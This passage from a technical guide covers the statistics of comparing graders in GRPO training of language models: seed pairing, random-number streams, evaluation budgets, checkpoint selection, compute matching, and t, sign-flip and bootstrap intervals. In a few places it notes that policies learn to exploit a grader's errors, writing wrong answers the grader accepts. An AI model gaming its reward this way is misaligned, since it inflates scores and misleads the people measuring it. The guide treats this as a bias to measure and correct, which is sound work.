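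Drawing every random number from a single generator can cause similar trouble. An answer that is ten tokens longer uses ten extra numbers and shifts every later draw, including the next shuffle of the prompts. A language-model judge that samples its verdicts from the same generator would misalign the two runs' draws as soon as it graded the first answer.

Paired runs can also diverge before the grader affects them. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how the software batches the work and on the type of accelerator. In Zhang's main experiment, the first answers were byte-identical in four of the five pairs and different in the fifth. Across two other model families, nine of ten pairs started identically.

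*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) pretrained a 150-million-parameter model twice with the same seed, code and settings. On the evaluation set where the two runs differed most, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.6 to 15.6% apart, depending on the step. These figures come from pretraining and do not transfer directly to GRPO, but they show that the same seed does not guarantee the same model.

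A team can measure this problem by training twice with the old grader on each of several seeds. If runs with the same seed differ as much as runs with different seeds, sharing seeds between the arms cannot help. More generally, if repeats are equally consistent in both arms, the correlation between arms that share seeds cannot exceed the correlation between repeats.

### Keeping the random numbers aligned

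*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) identifies two main sources of variation between runs: the initial weights and the stream of data each agent sees. If each source of randomness has its own random number generator, drawing extra numbers for one doesn't change the numbers drawn for another. A training program might use separate generators for the adapter's initial values, the order of prompts, the sampling of answers and the grader. A longer answer then uses extra numbers only from the sampling generator, so the prompts arrive in the same order in both arms.

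One seed number can start all of these generators, as it does in *WinDOM*. Pairing depends on which parts of the program draw from the same sequence afterwards.

Even with separate generators, an extra draw in one arm shifts every later number from that generator. Event-keyed draws avoid this by computing each random number from a label instead of taking the next one in a sequence. For GRPO, the label could combine the seed, step, prompt, answer number and token position. The 300th token of the third answer would then get the same random number in both arms, however many tokens each arm had generated before it.

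Sakib used event keys, a method credited to Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), to decide when simulated office tools would fail. Each key contained the tool, the record it acted on and how many times the agent had tried that action. It left out free text, so an agent could not avoid a failure by rewording its request.

*OSCC* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined event keys with separate streams in Leduc poker, a small card game that researchers often use for testing. To compare two actions, it dealt the same cards in both continuations but drew the players' later moves from separate streams. Over 100,000 comparisons, this reduced the variance of the difference in returns by 56%, from 41.1 to 18.1.

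In a small test with three seeds, the improvement did not carry over to training. For every seed, the policy trained with independent draws was harder for an ideal opponent to exploit than the one trained with shared draws. Hu and colleagues also built a selection rule that uses shared draws only when calibration data confirm that they help, and independent draws otherwise.

Event keys work best for random events outside the policy, such as prompt order or tool failures. They cannot keep two answers similar once the policies have diverged. Both policies may use the same random number to sample the 300th token, but if one is finishing a proof while the other is still restating the problem, they will sample unrelated words.

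### Seed correlations in GRPO runs

How much of the shared luck survives to the end of training is an empirical question. Few GRPO studies report a seed correlation, but readers can calculate one if a paper gives the score of every run. They can also do so from the standard deviation of each arm (σ₁ and σ₀) and of the paired differences (s_D), by rearranging the variance formula:

ρ = (σ₁² + σ₀² − s_D²) / (2σ₁σ₀)

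*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with its variant VEPO, using three paired seeds. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two methods had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points across seeds. The paired differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The formula gives a seed correlation of about 0.98. The table also includes the study's other model and the two experiments by Sakib, which compared shared with independent noise.

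| Comparison | Score | Seeds | Seed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and VEPO, 1.5B | Final accuracy in mathematics | 3 | 0.98 |
| GRPO and VEPO, 7B | Final accuracy in mathematics | 3 | 0.81 |
| Sakib, grading errors | Average success during training | 3 | 0.82 |
| Sakib, grading errors | Final success | 3 | 0.98 |
| Sakib, tool failures | Average success during training | 3 | −0.39 |
| Sakib, tool failures | Final success | 3 | −0.82 |

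These numbers are weak evidence that seed correlations in GRPO are usually positive. Three pairs of unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.8 about a fifth of the time. None of the comparisons replaced one grader with another, although Sakib's experiment with grading errors changed how those errors were shared within a group.

Hardware may also explain the high correlations in that experiment. One of its three pairs trained on a different type of accelerator from the other two, and that pair had the highest scores in both arms. When Sakib repeated a run from another pair on that type of accelerator, the score rose. A team that uses one type of accelerator throughout might therefore see a lower correlation.

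Singh and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a grader comparison. They retrained Qwen3-4B on the same twelve seeds, replacing the lenient grader with a strict one that accepts only boxed answers. Accuracy changed by +0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +3.6. This interval implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. A similar comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, trained for twice the usual budget, gave a gain of 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.6) and a standard deviation of about 2.1.

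These standard deviations show how precise the paired comparisons were, but not how much of that precision came from pairing, which also depends on how much the scores varied within each arm. Singh and colleagues released the evaluation logs of every run, so anyone could calculate the missing correlations.

### The cost of pairing with four seeds

Pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, which matters when there are few seeds. With four seeds, a paired analysis estimates the standard deviation from four differences and has 3 degrees of freedom. An unpaired analysis uses all eight scores and has 6 degrees of freedom if the arms vary equally. The paired estimate of the spread is therefore less certain, and the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.45 to 3.18 standard errors.

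Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if it reduces the standard error by enough to make up for this. With equal standard deviations in the two arms, the condition is

3.18 × √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/4) < 2.45 × √(2σ²/4)

which simplifies to ρ > 1 − (2.45/3.18)², or about 0.41. The break-even correlation falls quickly as the number of seeds grows:

| Seeds per arm | Multiplier, paired | Multiplier, unpaired | Break-even seed correlation |
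|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 2.14 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 2.07 | 0.11 |
| 22 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

Pairing halves the degrees of freedom, which barely widens the interval with the 22 seeds in Sharma's simulation. With four seeds, this widening can outweigh the benefit of pairing. Suppose scores in each arm have a standard deviation of one point. With four independent runs per arm, the unpaired interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the estimate. The paired interval extends 2.3 points if the seed correlation is zero, 1.7 if it is 0.4 and 1.0 if it is 0.8.

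The loss of precision comes from the paired analysis, not from using the same seeds in both arms. A team could share seeds and still calculate an unpaired interval. If the seed correlation were positive, this interval would be wider than its stated confidence requires, which is a safe error. If the correlation were negative, the interval would be too narrow and would exclude the true effect more than 5% of the time. A paired interval is valid in both cases, so it is the better default when nobody knows the correlation. At worst, with a correlation of zero, it is typically about 30% wider than the unpaired interval.

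### Choosing the analysis before seeing the scores

Four finished pairs are too few to estimate the seed correlation reliably, so the choice to use the paired analysis should not depend on whether their sample correlation exceeds 0.41. If the scores in the two arms are unrelated and normally distributed, the sample correlation of four pairs is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. It will exceed 0.41 about 30% of the time and 0.8 about 10% of the time. Even an observed correlation of 0.8 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.70 to nearly 1.

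The same problem affects any correlation across a few seeds. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that its method gained more on seeds where it lengthened the answers more. The correlation was 0.65 over five seeds for one model and 0.92 over three for another, and neither was statistically significant. Even with 22 seeds, Sharma's lowest correlation, 0.68, has an approximate interval from 0.36 to 0.86.

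Calculating both intervals and reporting the narrower one also makes false positives more common. Suppose the graders are equally good, the arms vary equally and the seed correlation is zero. Each interval on its own excludes zero 5% of the time. The narrower of the two excludes it about 7.5% of the time, because choosing the narrower interval favors underestimates of the spread.

Pairing up runs after the fact is worse, because four old-grader runs and four new-grader runs with unrelated seeds can be matched in 24 ways, and some will make the differences look very consistent. The team has to launch the runs as pairs, and it has to choose the paired or unpaired analysis before it sees any final scores. If it bases that choice on an estimated seed correlation, the estimate should come from earlier runs with a similar recipe.

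## Spending a fixed training and evaluation budget

A fixed budget can go toward more pairs of training runs or a more thorough test of each trained policy. Both make the estimate of Δ more precise, but often by very different amounts.

### Training noise and evaluation noise

A policy that samples its answers gets a slightly different score each time it takes the same test. Paired differences therefore vary for two reasons: different seeds produce different policies, and the evaluation measures each policy imperfectly. Let τ be the standard deviation that the paired differences would have across seeds if the evaluation were perfectly precise. Let ω be the standard deviation of the noise that the evaluation adds to one paired difference when both policies answer every problem once. With n seeds and k answers per problem,

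Var(mean paired difference) = τ²/n + ω²/(n × k)

Extra seeds shrink both parts, while extra answers shrink only the second.

In an invented example, the test has 200 problems. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a single answer has variance p(1 − p). Suppose this variance averages 0.12 over the test for each policy, and τ is 3 percentage points. Then ω² = (0.12 + 0.12)/200 = 0.0012, and ω is about 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table multiplies the standard error by 3.18 for four seeds and 2.36 for eight.

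| Seeds | Training runs | Answers per problem | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1.62 | ± 5.2 points |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 1.53 | ± 4.9 |
| 4 | 8 | Unlimited | 1.50 | ± 4.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 1.15 | ± 2.7 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 1.22 | ± 2.9 |

Doubling the number of seeds nearly halves the interval, while quadrupling the number of test answers barely narrows it. The last row uses the same total number of test answers as the first, spread over twice as many policies.

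Evaluation is cheap, though, so it would be a mistake to skimp on it. If training one pair costs C and sampling one more answer per problem from both policies costs c, the most precise estimate for a given total cost comes from

k = (ω/τ) × √(C/c)

An ordinary run in Singh and colleagues' study sampled about 37,000 answers during training, roughly 187 times as many as one pass over 200 problems. If only sampling counts toward the budget, the best k in the example is about 16 answers per problem. Reaching the same precision with 8 or 32 answers per problem takes less than 4% more sampling, but reaching it with a single answer takes about twice as much.

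### How large the two parts are

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured both parts for small agents that learn to pick up a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world. Agents with and without a memory trained on the same 30 seeds, and each final agent then played the same 64 test maps three more times.

Evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance of the paired differences. With one evaluation per run, an experimenter would need 43 paired seeds to detect a true gap of 5 points with 80% probability. Three evaluations per run would reduce this to 36, and even unlimited evaluation would reduce it only to about 32.

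The results were very different for a yes-or-no summary of the same runs. Reveron-Fonseca counted a run as having "acquired" the task if two consecutive validation scores passed a threshold. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this measure, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. For this measure, using three evaluations reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46. A team comparing graders should therefore compare scores rather than count successful runs.

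Training noise can also exceed test sampling error in language models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the sampling error of a test this size at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at about twice that. Every effect of data or recipe that they had measured from single runs was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their best and worst seeds.

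These numbers come from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may vary more or less. Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Very thorough evaluation does not remove the variation between training seeds. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own majority-vote answers and sampled 128 answers per problem to score it. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on three training seeds.

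When the two arms are very similar, evaluation noise can instead be the larger source of spread. Singh and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed only the method for choosing training prompts. They scored the same 24 pairs of policies on 200 problems and on 1,543 others. The reported intervals imply that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the small test and 0.7 on the large one. If the evaluation variance is inversely proportional to the number of problems, τ was only about 0.5 points, and most of the spread on the small test came from the evaluation.

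Changing the grader can separate the arms much more. In the same paper's two comparisons of a strict and a lenient grader, the paired differences had standard deviations of about 4.3 and 2.1 points, so the 3 points in the invented example are plausible. A team can estimate its own τ² by subtracting the variance due to evaluation from the observed variance of the paired differences. With four pairs the estimate is rough, but it may still show whether τ² or the evaluation variance is larger.

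Evaluation noise is also large on very small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine fixed models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. The noise was largest on two competition tests with 30 and 40 questions, where each question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation in the paper's final results was 4.8 points on the 30-question test and 0.3 on a test with 500 questions.

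Suppose a team used the 30-problem test and each score had a standard deviation of 5 points from evaluation alone. With τ = 3 and four seeds, the standard error would be 3.8 points. Doubling the seeds would lower it to 2.7, but keeping four seeds and evaluating each policy ten times would lower it to 1.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations on benchmarks this small.

### Test problems as a source of uncertainty

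So far we have treated the test problems as fixed. A claim about other problems of the same kind is less certain, because policies trained with the new grader do better on some problems whatever the seed, and a different test might contain fewer of those problems. If this advantage has a standard deviation of β across problems, a test with M problems adds β²/M to the variance, and training more seeds does not reduce this term.

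In the grid-world audit, estimating the gap to within ±5 points required 21 paired seeds for a claim about the 64 test maps and 178 for a claim about new maps. Adding maps would take far less compute than training the extra seeds. For language models too, a team with a fixed number of test answers should generally spread them over more problems before sampling more answers to each.

How much the choice of problems matters depends on how similar the policies are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025; not the Wang who studied judge hacking) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. When both models answered the same questions, sampling the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered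 the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Those figures describe two fixed models and leave out variation between training runs. Wang also warns against relying on learning curves, which usually come from scoring every checkpoint on the same questions. Two curves can stay clearly apart throughout training because those questions happen to suit one arm.

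A crossed bootstrap combines the uncertainty from seeds and from problems. It starts with a table with a row for each seed and a column for each problem. Each cell holds the new-grader policy's accuracy on that problem minus the old-grader policy's.

1. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw M columns in the same way, using the same columns for every row.
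3. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Singh and colleagues applied this check to all their main comparisons. The study of prompt choice shows why it is useful, because the 24 pairs of runs were the same on both tests:

| Test problems | Estimated gain | 95% interval over seeds | Crossed interval |
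|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.7 points | 0.1 to 1.3 | −0.4 to 1.7 |
| 1,543 | 0.8 points | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

The results on the 200 problems were good evidence that the gain would recur with new seeds, but not that it would recur on new problems. The crossed interval had also touched zero in two earlier studies with the same 200 problems, one with 12 seeds and one with 24. Scoring the policies on more problems settled the question for problems of this kind.

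The appendix to *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of training for AI agents, describes a related method called the hierarchical bootstrap. The method draws seeds, then draws test items separately within each seed. This suits experiments in which every run has its own test. When all runs share one test, the effects of which items are drawn average out across seeds, which makes the interval too narrow for a claim about new items.

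A bootstrap cannot make up for having few seeds. Resampling three seeds in step 1 gives only ten different combinations, so *How Much, Then Where* describes the coverage of its intervals as approximate. With four seeds, a simple bootstrap over seeds gives an interval only about half as wide as the t interval, because it ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from four values. A four-seed comparison should therefore report the t interval over seeds as its main result and use the crossed bootstrap to check whether the choice of problems adds much uncertainty.

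### What to fix in advance

Each choice about the evaluation gives the experimenters a chance to pick whichever option favors the new grader, even if they don't mean to. Before the first run starts, they should write down:

- the test problems, separate from the training prompts and from any problems used for tuning;
- the number of answers per problem, equal in both arms;
- the decoding settings, including the temperature, prompt format and length limit;
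- the rule for choosing which checkpoint to score;
- the evaluation grader and the answer formats it accepts.

Decoding settings can change scores by more than most graders do. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 15 points with the temperature, and that the same model's score on the 30-problem test varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. They recommend tuning the decoding settings for each model. In a grader comparison, tuning each policy on the test would inflate both scores, so it is safer to use other problems to choose one setting for both policies.

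Greedy decoding doesn't remove the noise. When Xu and colleagues ran an untrained model twice with greedy decoding on the same 200 problems, 7.5% of the verdicts changed, nine from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of these changes came from the way the software processes requests in batches. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%.

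Length limits are a particular risk because graders may reward different lengths. One model in the same study learned from a wordier teacher, and the share of its answers cut off at the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. As a result, the most effective training method appeared to destroy the most abilities. A team should set the limit high enough for both arms and report how often answers from each arm reach it.

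### Which checkpoint to score

Picking the best of several checkpoints by test score favors those that got lucky in evaluation. On the invented 200-problem test, a policy's score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points with one answer per problem. If a run has 16 equally good checkpoints, the highest score will on average be about 4.3 points above their true accuracy. With eight answers per problem, the excess is about 1.5 points.

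The excess from picking each run's best checkpoint largely cancels in the paired difference if both arms have the same number of checkpoints and similar noise. Otherwise, it biases the comparison. Suppose the team saved 20 checkpoints from each new-grader run and 5 from each old-grader run. With one answer per problem, the new grader would appear to lead by about 1.7 points even if all the checkpoints were equally good. Larger swings in accuracy during training also raise an arm's best score, so picking the best checkpoint can favor a grader that makes training unstable and can hide a late collapse.

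Singh and colleagues instead score the first checkpoint at or after the end of the budget, regardless of earlier scores. This rule avoids the bias, but the result depends on a single checkpoint. One of their variants finished 0.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO, although the differences at the previous two evaluations were −0.3 and +0.5. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints is a reasonable alternative if the plan specifies it.

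A team that intends to deploy the best checkpoint can select it fairly by using one set of problems for selection and another for the final score. In a later experiment, Reveron-Fonseca chose checkpoints on 32 validation maps and scored them on 64 new ones, which stayed sealed until the analysis was fixed. In a grader comparison, the evaluation grader should also score the validation answers, since selecting with the training grader might favor the checkpoint that best exploits that grader's errors.

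### Which grader to score with

Using one arm's training grader for the evaluation usually favors that arm. Suppose two policies both solve 60% of the test problems, and the new grader accepts 95% of correct answers from either. The policy trained with it has learned to write the kind of wrong answer that it accepts, so it accepts 30% of that policy's wrong answers and 10% of the other's. The measured scores are

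- new-grader policy: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 69%
- old-grader policy: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 61%

The two policies are equally accurate, but the one trained with the new grader appears to be 8 points better. Adding seeds or test problems would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

An exact answer key is the best evaluation grader where one exists. Otherwise, a third grader from a different model family, checked against human labels on answers from both arms, is better than either training grader. The plan must also specify whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts as correct. This choice can matter more than the effect under study. In one of Singh and colleagues' comparisons, requiring boxed answers raised the estimated gain from 0.8 to 2.8 points because two runs had stopped boxing theirs.

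Formatting may also explain part of the weak seed's poor result in the Greek experiment. That model failed to write the requested final line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. A second score that ignores format would help separate poor reasoning from poor formatting, as long as the main score is named in the plan.

### When one grader costs more

A better grader is often slower or more expensive, so the budget has to specify what is the same for both arms. In another invented example, each update uses 64 answers, and 500 updates with a rule-based checker take 10 GPU-hours at $3 per GPU-hour. The new grader is a language model that costs $0.002 per answer and makes each update take 40% longer.

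| Held equal | Updates with the checker | Updates with the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 500 | 500 |
| Tokens generated by the policy | 500 | 500, if answers are equally long |
| GPU time | 500 | 357 |
| Money | 500 | 141 |

Comparing graders after equal numbers of updates shows which one improves the policy more per update. Comparing them at equal token counts accounts for any extra text a method generates, and the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Equal GPU time matters to a team with a fixed allocation on its own machines, while equal spending matters to a team that pays for everything it uses. Spending can also include the one-time cost of labels for building the grader, which matters less the more often the team uses the grader.

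For each run, the matched-compute protocol of Singh and colleagues counts all the tokens generated in training, including those later discarded, and the GPU time of every training stage. Each run for their main model had a budget of 12.25 million tokens.

The elaborate reward that led by 1.5 points at equal updates but trailed by 14.3 at equal tokens is a dense reward, which gives separate credit to each part of a solution. In that comparison, the trainer cut every answer at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of continuations that succeeded. By the end of the token budget, training with the dense reward had completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO.

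A repeat on twelve new seeds gave a similar result and included cheaper versions. The figures are differences from ordinary GRPO in percentage points:

| Continuations per cut | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The dense reward trails by less at equal time than at equal tokens because a GPU can generate many continuations at once and doesn't have to train on them. Ordinary GRPO spends 61% of its time on weight updates, so with the same number of tokens it takes 0.43 hours per run, compared with 0.14 hours for the dense reward with four continuations.

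The opposite can happen with a method that needs computation but no extra text. The variant that ended 0.7 points ahead in the checkpoint example used a small model to predict success and subtracted the prediction from the reward. It led by that much when compared at equal tokens (95% interval 0.2 to 1.2). Fitting the small model made training take about a quarter longer, and at equal time the variant trailed by 0.7 points (0.1 to 1.2). A reward model that scores answers without writing text could show the same pattern.

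Generated tokens are also a poor measure when the grader is itself a language model. A token from a 120-billion-parameter judge takes more compute to generate than one from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and counting only the policy's tokens leaves out the judge's compute. GPU time or money is usually a better common unit in that case.

A team can use the same training runs to compare the arms under each kind of budget if it saves checkpoints throughout and logs the updates, tokens, time and cost at each one. It can then compare checkpoints that match on any of these measures. This works only if the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length of the run. Singh and colleagues kept the rate constant in most studies, so stopping a run early gave the same policy as planning a shorter run. If the rate falls to zero at the end of a run, a halfway checkpoint would understate what a run of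 half the length could achieve.

The length of each training run also affects the answer. In a longer study of prompt choice, the new method led by 1.9 points at the usual budget but by only 0.5 points (−0.5 to +1.6) at twice that budget. Shorter runs would let a team run more seeds, but they would estimate the grader's effect on briefly trained policies. If the team plans to train for longer, the effect may be quite different.

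## What four seeds can and cannot resolve

The team in the invented example has shown that its new grader is about 7 points more accurate than the old one on 2,000 labelled answers. The team then trains four pairs of policies, one pair per seed, and scores all eight with the same evaluation grader. The paired differences are +2.9, +0.4, −0.8 and +2.3 percentage points.

### The interval for four differences

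mean = (2.9 + 0.4 − 0.8 + 2.3) / 4 = 1.2

standard deviation = √[(1.7² + 0.8² + 2.0² + 1.1²) / 3] = 1.71

standard error = 1.71 / √4 = 0.85

95% interval = 1.2 ± 3.18 × 0.85, or −1.5 to +3.9

The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. It is much larger than the usual 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from four numbers can be far from the true one. The t distribution accounts for this if the differences are roughly normal.

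The outcome claim is unresolved because the data are compatible with a loss of 1.5 points, no effect, or a worthwhile gain of almost 4 points. The result also doesn't show that the two graders train equally good policies. That would require the whole interval to fit inside a margin agreed in advance, and the interval is 5.4 points wide. None of this weakens the grader claim, whose interval was well above zero even after correcting for clustering.

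The single negative difference was enough to prevent a positive finding, because with four seeds a 95% t interval can lie entirely above zero only if every seed improves. If one seed does not improve, the most favourable case is a difference of zero on that seed and the same gain x on the other three. The mean is then 0.75x and the standard error 0.25x, which puts the mean 3.0 standard errors above zero, just short of the required 3.18.

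Even when all four seeds improve, the interval for the mean difference can include zero. Differences of +3.4, +0.2, +0.1 and +1.1 average +1.2, with an interval from −1.2 to +3.6. Differences of +1.9, +0.9, +0.7 and +1.3 have the same mean but vary less, so their interval is narrower, from +0.4 to +2.0.

### How many seeds would be enough

If the standard deviation stays at 1.71, the interval narrows to about ±1 point with 14 seeds. At the same standard deviation, an experiment needs about 18 seeds for 80% power to detect a true effect of 1.2 points, meaning an 80% chance that its interval will exclude zero.

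| Paired seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval | Effect detectable with 80% power | The same effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 points | 5.6 points | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The last column applies to any experiment with four paired seeds. Such an experiment can reliably detect only effects at least about twice as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences.

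If the true effect is 1.2 points, a four-seed experiment has about 17% power. The few experiments that do find a positive effect will overestimate it, at about 2.1 points on average, because a small true effect usually passes the test only when chance makes it look larger. A team that publishes only its successful comparisons will overstate the benefit of its graders.

These plans depend on a standard deviation that is itself uncertain. With four differences, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, which here is about 1.0 to 6.4 points. Detecting a difference of 1.2 points could therefore take anywhere from 8 to more than 200 seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studies variation between training runs of speech models, has the same problem with a plan based on six runs. It interprets one entry of 94 seeds as "more than anyone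 will train" and describes its seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The observed effect is also a poor basis for planning, because it is just as uncertain. It is better to plan for the smallest gain that would justify switching graders. At a standard deviation of 1.71, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 8 pairs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 25.

A team can add seeds to an unresolved experiment, but it should not keep adding them until the interval excludes zero. Testing once after 4 seeds and again after 18, each time at the 5% level, can produce false positives in up to 10% of experiments. The team can instead decide beforehand to test at the 1% level after 4 seeds and at the 4% level after 18, which keeps the overall false positive rate to at most 5%.

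### The limits of an exact test

The t interval assumes the differences are roughly normal, and four values are too few to check this. A sign-flip test needs fewer assumptions. *Multiple testing* (2026) credits the idea to Ronald Fisher, who applied it to data Charles Darwin had collected.

The test assumes that the choice of grader made no difference to training. Under that assumption, the labels "new" and "old" are interchangeable within each pair, so each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign.

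1. Write down the sizes of the differences without their signs: 2.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.3.
2. List every way to assign plus and minus signs. Four pairs have 2⁴ = 16 assignments.
3. Compute the mean for each assignment.
4. Count the assignments whose mean is at least as large as the observed one. Their share is the one-sided p-value. For a two-sided test, also count means of −1.2 or lower.

Three of the 16 assignments have a mean of at least 1.2. They are the observed one, the one with all four signs positive (1.6), and the one with only the 0.4 negative (1.4). The one-sided p-value is 3/16, or 0.19, and the two-sided p-value is 6/16, or 0.375. A paired t-test on the same data gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25.

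The p-value is smallest when the new grader improves the score on every seed. Only one of the 16 possible assignments is then as extreme in the positive direction, so the one-sided p-value is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the two-sided value is 2/16 = 0.125. An exact test on four seeds therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if every policy trained with the new grader scores 20 points higher than the one it is paired with.

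*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) states that with n pairs the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ, so the minimum is 0.0625 for five seeds and 0.031 for six. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), which compares networks trained on correct and on random labels, reached this minimum in two of its comparisons. In both, all five seeds showed a difference in the same direction, which gave a p-value of 0.0625. Correcting for seven tests raised both p-values to 0.4375.

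Eight seeds allow a much smaller p-value than four. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 24 block-stacking plans that an exact checker had accepted. The original model solved 1 of 80 new problems, while the fine-tuned models solved between 45 and 70. All eight seeds improved, which gives a p-value of 2/256, or 0.0078. A tiny effect would give the same p-value if it were positive on every seed, so the effect's size must be estimated separately.

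The test still assumes that positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely. As *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* notes, pairing alone does not guarantee this. For example, a grader might add 1 point on nine seeds out of ten and subtract 9 points on the tenth. Its average effect is zero, but all four seeds would improve in 66% of experiments.

A four-seed study should list its four differences beside the t interval. If that interval excludes zero, the finding depends on assuming the differences are normally distributed, because an exact test on the same data could not have confirmed it.

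### Why a bootstrap of four seeds is too narrow

A percentile bootstrap resamples the four differences with replacement, averages each resample, and keeps the middle 95% of those averages. For the invented data, this interval is −0.2 to +2.6 points, about half the width of the t interval.

The bootstrap interval is narrower than the t interval for two reasons. First, the bootstrap treats the four values as the whole population, so its averages vary by only √(3/4), or 0.87, of the usual standard error. Second, its interval extends about 1.96 of these smaller standard errors on each side of the mean, while the t interval extends 3.18 of the usual ones. The bootstrap interval is therefore about 0.87 × 1.96 / 3.18 = 0.53 times as wide. If the differences are normal, a nominal 95% interval of this width contains the true effect only about 81% of the time.

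With three seeds the procedure breaks down. The chance that all three draws pick the lowest difference is 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the interval runs from the lowest observed difference to the highest. It therefore excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign. If there is no effect and the differences are symmetric around zero, this happens a quarter of the time.

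In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) made small changes to the training of image and text classifiers and compared the results on three paired seeds, using an adjusted form of the bootstrap and a sign-flip test. In five of the six comparisons with a real change, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the sign-flip p-value was never below 0.24.

Du required both methods to agree before declaring an improvement, and no comparison passed. None could have passed with three seeds, because the smallest possible sign-flip p-value is 0.25 (Du's values of 0.24 come from sampling the sign assignments at random). Du intends the requirement as a safeguard, but with three seeds it rules out declaring any improvement, whether the gain is half a point or 50 points. The control comparisons can't show how often the methods produce false positives, because Du ran the same program twice with the same seeds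 and every difference was exactly zero.

These problems are older than reinforcement learning for language models. Patterson and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues (2018) as finding that common practice in the field produced weak statistical evidence. Colas and colleagues (2018) used power analysis to calculate how many seeds a comparison needs. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of results before averaging.

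For the four invented differences, the interquartile mean is +1.35, the average of +0.4 and +2.3. Patterson and colleagues say this measure works best across collections of tasks, where a few very easy or impossible ones would dominate an ordinary average. With the seeds of a single experiment, it may discard the failures a team most needs to know about, such as a policy that has learned to exploit its grader's errors.

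They recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, but with many more runs. In one of their examples, about 5% of runs failed badly. A sample of ten runs contained no failures, and four of the 95% intervals they calculated from it missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval.

### Why pooling the answers is wrong

Treating every answer as an independent sample understates the uncertainty. Suppose each of the eight policies wrote 16 answers to each of 500 test problems, and about 60% were correct. Each arm then has 32,000 answers, which would give a standard error of 0.39 points and an interval from 0.4 to 2.0, excluding zero.

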